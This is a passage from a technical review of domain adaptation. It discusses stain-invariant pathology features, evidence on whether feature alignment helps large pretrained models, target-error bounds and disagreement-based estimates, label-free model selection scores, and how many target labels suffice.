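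The adaptor did little harm but brought little benefit, at least at hospitals that had supplied training patches. Zhang did not test a new hospital, where removing the hospital signal might matter more. Accuracy at identifying the hospital fell to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests the test used the same domain head that the features were trained against, and a newly trained classifier might still identify the hospital.

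Matched images give stronger results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which trains on the PLISM images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Given a patch, the network has to find the same location among 900 candidates from another combination of stain and scanner. All the candidates share that combination, so the network can't use stain or scanner to identify the match. In terms of the connectivity theory, the matched images link the same tissue across domains directly, so training doesn't rely on random colour changes to create those links.

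SPECTRA improved the average AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks for all seven models tested. It also raised a robustness index, which is higher when a patch's neighbours share its class rather than its medical centre. For Phikon-v2, the index rose from 0.47 to 0.84. Since the developers used this index to decide when to stop training, the classification results are better evidence. However, fine-tuning made several models' probabilities less well calibrated.

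### Whether alignment still helps

Adaptation improves accuracy less when the pretrained network is better. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods, including DANN and CDAN, on networks of similar size with the same pretraining data. For adaptation from photographs to clip art in DomainNet, the best method improved on source-only accuracy by a relative 20% with ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, a newer transformer. Source-only training with Swin reached 55.5% accuracy, higher than the best published result for adaptation with ResNet-50 (54.5%).

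*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (July 2026) trained a small classifier on frozen language-model features of product and restaurant reviews, then tested it on movie reviews and financial news. On movie reviews, alignment barely helped. No combination of losses raised any model's macro F1 score by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by up to 0.03.

The financial results varied much more. The table gives macro F1 for two sizes of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, and for FinBERT, which had further pretraining on financial text. The contrastive loss in the last row uses source labels to pull together the representations of reviews with the same sentiment.

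| Loss added | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.978 |

Alignment doubled the smallest model's score, but DANN lowered FinBERT's from 0.902 to 0.796. The study's explanation is that DANN made the classifier discard financial information that FinBERT already had. Class proportions could also have contributed, since about 49% of the reviews were positive, compared with 61% of the financial texts. Given that difference, the counting argument implies that under perfect alignment the error rates on the two domains would add up to at least 0.12. But MMD also aligns the features, and it did not lower FinBERT's score.

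However, the financial test had only 93 examples, so FinBERT's drop is about ten texts, and every figure in the table comes from a single run. The smallest model's starting score is also suspiciously low, since labelling every text positive would score 0.38. Some of its large gain may come from correcting a bias towards one label. An eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 0.421 without alignment but scored 0.944 in a different set-up that adapted to movie reviews first, so differences in training procedure can evidently outweigh the effect of alignment here. Alignment also used the test texts themselves, without labels, so the results are weak evidence of performance on new financial news.

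Larger experiments in computer vision confirm that unlabelled target data are still useful, though not necessarily for alignment. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models on street scenes from a video game to label every pixel of real street photographs. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. A large DINOv2 model with its pretrained layers frozen and no target data averaged 65.5% over three real datasets. The best of six earlier methods designed for new domains scored 55.9%, though those methods used older networks.

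Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned a large model on unlabelled photographs from one of the real datasets, which raised its score on that dataset from 71.9% to 78.2%. The gain came from self-training on the model's own predictions, with help from a second pretrained model that finds object boundaries. The method has no loss that matches source and target feature distributions.

A large model can also serve as a fixed reference. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a smaller network, in both domains, to reproduce the features that a frozen DINOv2 produces for the same image. Because the training compares two sets of features for one image, it can't match a target image to a source image of the wrong class, as DANN can. But the result is limited by how well DINOv2 arranges the classes across domains.

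These studies show that invariance isn't necessary for transfer, as Siry and colleagues had concluded from earlier networks. Contrastive pretraining relies instead on the assumption that images of the same class are more strongly connected across domains than images of different classes. Estimating the strength of those connections requires target labels, which Shen and colleagues used for their analysis but a developer wouldn't have. Developers using a large public model usually haven't chosen the pretraining data or the augmentations either, and have to judge whether these covered the kind of shift in their application.

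*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026) simulated five hospitals by recolouring slide images, and tested each model on a simulated hospital it hadn't seen. On frozen features from a pathology model, training for stain invariance raised the AUC from 92.3% to 93.4%. Hua and Zhou then tested their methods on slides from 150 patients at other institutions, imaged at a different magnification. None did better than chance, which they attribute to the change in scale rather than to the stain.

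## Estimating target error without target labels

Hua and Zhou had labels for the slides from other institutions, so they could tell that their models had failed there. A developer about to install a classifier at hospital B has only unlabelled patches from B. The impossibility theorems show that no method of estimating target error works for every shift, so any estimate the developer makes depends on an assumption about B's labels.

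### Computing published bounds

The classical bound includes an allowance for finite samples that depends on the VC dimension, V, which for a deep network is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights. If V is one million, the allowance for estimating the divergence stays above 1 until the developer has about 670 million unlabelled images from each domain.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds. None of the original papers had computed its full bound. Even under covariate shift with full support overlap, only three had no term that requires target labels, and two of those use complexity measures that nobody can compute for neural networks.

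The third uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a classifier whose weights include random noise. The allowance depends on how far training moved the weights away from a starting distribution, called the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson combined this idea with importance weighting:

average target error ≤ (weighted source error)/γ + β(K + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

Here β is the largest value of P_T(x)/P_S(x), K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained weights and the prior, m is the number of labelled examples, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 11, m is 40,000, γ is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and the weighted source error is 5%. If K is 2,000, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing. If K is 100, the bound is 16%.

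To keep K small, they trained the prior on part of the source data and calculated the bound on the rest. They tested four bounds on digits and chest X-rays. All four exceeded 1 with an ordinary prior, but some fell below 1 with the trained prior. The importance-weighted bound was the tightest of those that need no target labels.

These tests were favourable, however, because Breitholtz and Johansson built the domains so that the source contained every kind of image in the target, and they assumed the importance weights were exactly right. They point out that common adaptation tasks such as SVHN to MNIST have no such overlap.

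### Disagreement with other adapted networks

A developer may settle for an estimate instead of a guarantee. If a second network labelled every patch at B correctly, the share of patches on which it disagreed with the deployed classifier h would be h's target error. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) uses a set P of "check models" in place of this perfect network. By the triangle inequality,

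ε_T(h) ≤ max over h′ in P of ε_T(h, h′) + min over h′ in P of ε_T(h′).

The estimate is the largest disagreement, which the developer can measure on unlabelled patches. Measuring the other term, the target error of the best check model, requires labels. Chuang and colleagues also prove that the estimate differs from h's true error by at most the target error of the worst check model.

Their check models are networks with low source error and well-aligned features. To find the largest disagreement, they train a network with DANN, then train it further to disagree with h on target examples, penalizing increases in its source error or in the distance between its source and target feature distributions. The method therefore assumes that networks that do well on the alignment objective also do well on the target.

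The table gives the average gap between estimated and true target error, in percentage points, over 12 pairs of digit datasets and the six pairs in Office-31.

| Networks evaluated | Check models | Classical bound without λ* | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, digits | 7.3 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Source-only, Office-31 | 3.4 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| DANN, digits | 4.3 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| DANN, Office-31 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 8.8 |

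The classical bound usually overestimated the target error, even though Chuang and colleagues left out λ* and considered only networks with low source error. The estimate in the last column adds the fall in the network's average confidence to its source error, and it was usually too low.

The interval example shows how the check models can mislead the developer. Suppose h uses the flip, so its target error is 0. If P contains networks that use the shift, the largest disagreement is 1 and the developer rejects a perfect classifier. Now suppose h uses the shift, so its target error is 1. If training finds only check models that also use the shift, the estimate is 0 and the developer installs a classifier that is always wrong on the target.

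Different class proportions also distort the estimate. If the tumour share is 50% at A and 90% at B, the counting argument implies that a perfectly aligned check model with no source errors would give an error estimate of at least 40% for a classifier that makes no mistakes at B.

### The disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, don't require the second network to have aligned features. They train a "critic" h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is

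Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If y* is the true labelling rule, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. Nobody chose the true labels to make h look bad, whereas the critic's training does aim for the largest discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)],

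where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target examples, and the developer measures the first two terms on those examples. With 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the square root adds 11 percentage points. With 10,000 it adds 3.4.

The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on the assumption about the critic. Since the equation for y* is exact, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, but it is useful because a developer can reason about it. The critics are linear classifiers on the network's features, or on its logits (the class scores it computes before converting them to probabilities). If the true rule is also linear in those features, the best critic satisfies the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg cite earlier evidence that simple rules on pretrained features can stay accurate under large shifts.

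In the example of the two hospitals with swapped colours, whether the assumption holds depends on the features. Suppose h is the colour rule. If the features include shape, the shape rule is a critic with a discrepancy of 1, so the bound correctly allows an error of 100%. If the features include only colour, the assumption fails, because every critic has a discrepancy of 0 even though h is wrong about every patch at B.

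Domain-adversarial training pushes features towards this second case. A domain classifier that predicts "target" whenever h and h′ disagree is correct with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If no domain classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, no critic can have a positive discrepancy, whatever the target error is.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore report results for DANN and CDAN separately from those for other training methods. They used 11 image benchmarks, including Camelyon17, with δ = 0.01. In the table, an estimate is "valid" if the true error did not exceed it, and gaps are in percentage points.

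| Estimate | Average gap, other methods | Valid, other methods | Average gap, DANN and CDAN | Valid, DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Discrepancy on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

The confidence-threshold method comes from the paper by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues that gives the bell-curve example. It chooses a confidence level so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy, then uses the share of target examples above that level as its estimate of target accuracy. Its estimates were closer on average, but they were too optimistic for most shifts, especially when the true error was high.

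The 98.9% success rate was measured on familiar benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg also had target labels, which they used to confirm that replacing features with logits tightened the bound without making it invalid. The bound became invalid when they restricted the critic to too few feature dimensions. Without target labels, a developer facing a new kind of shift can't directly check whether the bound is valid, though Rosenfeld and Garg found that the critic's progress during training gives a rough warning.

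Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to tighten the bound by giving less weight to disagreement on target examples that a domain classifier rates as source-like. Where the two domains overlap, the critic's training rewards it both for agreeing with h and for disagreeing. For networks trained without a domain head, the change reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, below the 99% that δ = 0.01 is meant to ensure.

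Mishra and Liu also derive a version of the original bound for domains with different labelling rules. This version adds the term λ*, so an estimate that omits λ* may be too low under conditional shift.

### Choosing training settings

A developer also has to choose a method, a weight α for the alignment loss and a time to stop training. Each combination gives a different network, and without target labels the developer needs some other score to rank them. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, describe several:

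| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Source accuracy, with more weight on examples that are common in the target |
| Deep embedded validation | The same, calculated on learned features and adjusted to reduce its variance |
| Prediction entropy | How uncertain the network is about target examples |
| Soft neighbourhood density | How closely each target example's predictions resemble those for other target examples |
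| Circular validation | Source accuracy after adapting to the target and back, as in reverse validation |
| MixVal | Whether predictions stay consistent when target examples are blended together |

In the interval example, the learned features and predictions look the same for the shift and the flip, so none of these scores can distinguish the two maps if they use only them.

In practice, some scores are still much better than others. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 scores on 21 pairs of domains, using six adaptation methods. The rank correlation between score and target accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. The table shows the average target accuracy of the networks chosen by five selection rules. MCC is a method that discourages a network from confusing classes on target examples.

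| Rule for choosing the network | DANN | MMD | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 64.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Source accuracy | 62.4% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 62.8% | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Smallest MMD between domains | 51.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Target labels | 68.3% | 67.4% | 72.4% |

A source-only network chosen by source accuracy scored 63.5%. The V-measure, which compares clusters of target examples with the predicted classes, was the best score on average. With MCC, it achieved about 70% of the improvement over source-only training that target labels made possible. With DANN, the gain was only about one point.

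For all three methods, choosing the network with the smallest MMD gave much lower accuracy than source-only training. This is direct evidence against using the degree of alignment as a substitute for target accuracy. Careful selection was also important for DANN because only 24.9% of the networks saved during its training beat the source-only network.

Including the original network among the candidates doesn't necessarily keep the developer from choosing a worse one. Ericsson and colleagues also tested methods that adapt a trained network without access to the source data. On Office-Home, the source-only network had an average accuracy of 56.5%. When they used the entropy score to choose between it and networks adapted with one of these methods, the chosen networks were evidently confident in their predictions but had an average accuracy of 4.8%.

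Lalou and colleagues tested 20 older methods that don't train deep networks, and three that do, on 51 shifts in simulated data, images, text, tables and biomedical signals. They found a clear gap between choosing settings with these scores and choosing them with target labels. Even their realistic results depend partly on target labels, because they picked the score for each method by the average target accuracy it gave on the real datasets. Ericsson and colleagues also needed target labels to establish that the V-measure ranked first.

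A developer can also try to predict accuracy before adapting anything. Diniz and colleagues do this with the potential adaptability score (PAS), the nearest-class score described earlier. For each target example, let d₁ and d₂ be the cosine distances from its pretrained features to the nearest and second-nearest source class averages. PAS is the average of (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over all target examples. The developer computes it for every available pair of source domain and pretrained model and adapts only the highest-scoring pair, which saves much training.

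PAS is calculated as if the nearest source class were the correct one. In the contrastive pretraining example with swapped colours, a classifier labelled every patch at B correctly when the shape feature was twice as large as the colour feature, and every patch incorrectly when the sizes were reversed. In both cases d₁ is 0.4 and d₂ is 1.6, so PAS is 0.75. A high PAS is a good reason to try a combination first, but it is not an estimate of that combination's error.

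### Labelling a few hundred target examples

The alternative is to pay for some labels. Suppose a pathologist labels 400 randomly chosen patches from B, and the classifier is wrong on 60 of them, or 15%. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of a given model on n random examples is within

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

of its true error. For n = 400 and 95% confidence, this is 6.8 percentage points, so the target error is between about 8% and 22%. By comparison, the discrepancy bound on logits was 15 points from the true error on average, and it needed an assumption about the critic.

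This calculation assumes nothing about the shift, the features or the network, but it requires correct labels, a random sample and a classifier that the developer fixed before looking at the labels. If B's patches come from only a few patients, the result applies to those patients and may not hold for others. Halving the margin to 3.4 points takes 1,600 labels. Wilson and Cook report that labelling one Cityscapes photograph takes an hour and a half, so even 400 would take 600 hours. Label-free estimates therefore remain useful for some tasks.

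The same labels can help to choose between networks. For k candidates, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ) makes the margin hold for all of them at once. With 100 candidates, 400 labels give a margin of 10.2 points, and reducing it to 6.8 takes about 900 labels, a little more than twice as many as a single candidate needs. But with 1,350 candidates and 100 labels, roughly the numbers in the Alzheimer's comparison, the margin is 23 points, so the network with the best score could easily have come first by chance.

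Target labels can also improve the model. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear regression in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose each patient has 1,000 measurements, but the shift between hospitals affects the data in only five directions. Source data and unlabelled target data can then help identify the structure that the hospitals share, so that only a small correction has to be learned from target labels. Under three models of such shifts, Ha and Chen prove that the number of target labels needed grows with the dimension of the shift (here five), not with the number of measurements.

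A developer often won't know which kind of shift has occurred. To handle this, Ha and Chen start from several adapted models, each suited to a different assumption about the shift, and fine-tune each one on a few target labels. They then choose among the results with a small labelled validation set from the target. The number of validation labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models, much as in the calculation for 100 candidates.

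Their proofs cover linear models with squared error, so they don't establish how many target labels a deep network needs. They also assume that the shift has a simple structure. If the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels are generally not enough to train an accurate model, even with unlimited source data. However, 400 target labels would still be enough to estimate the model's error to within 6.8 percentage points.
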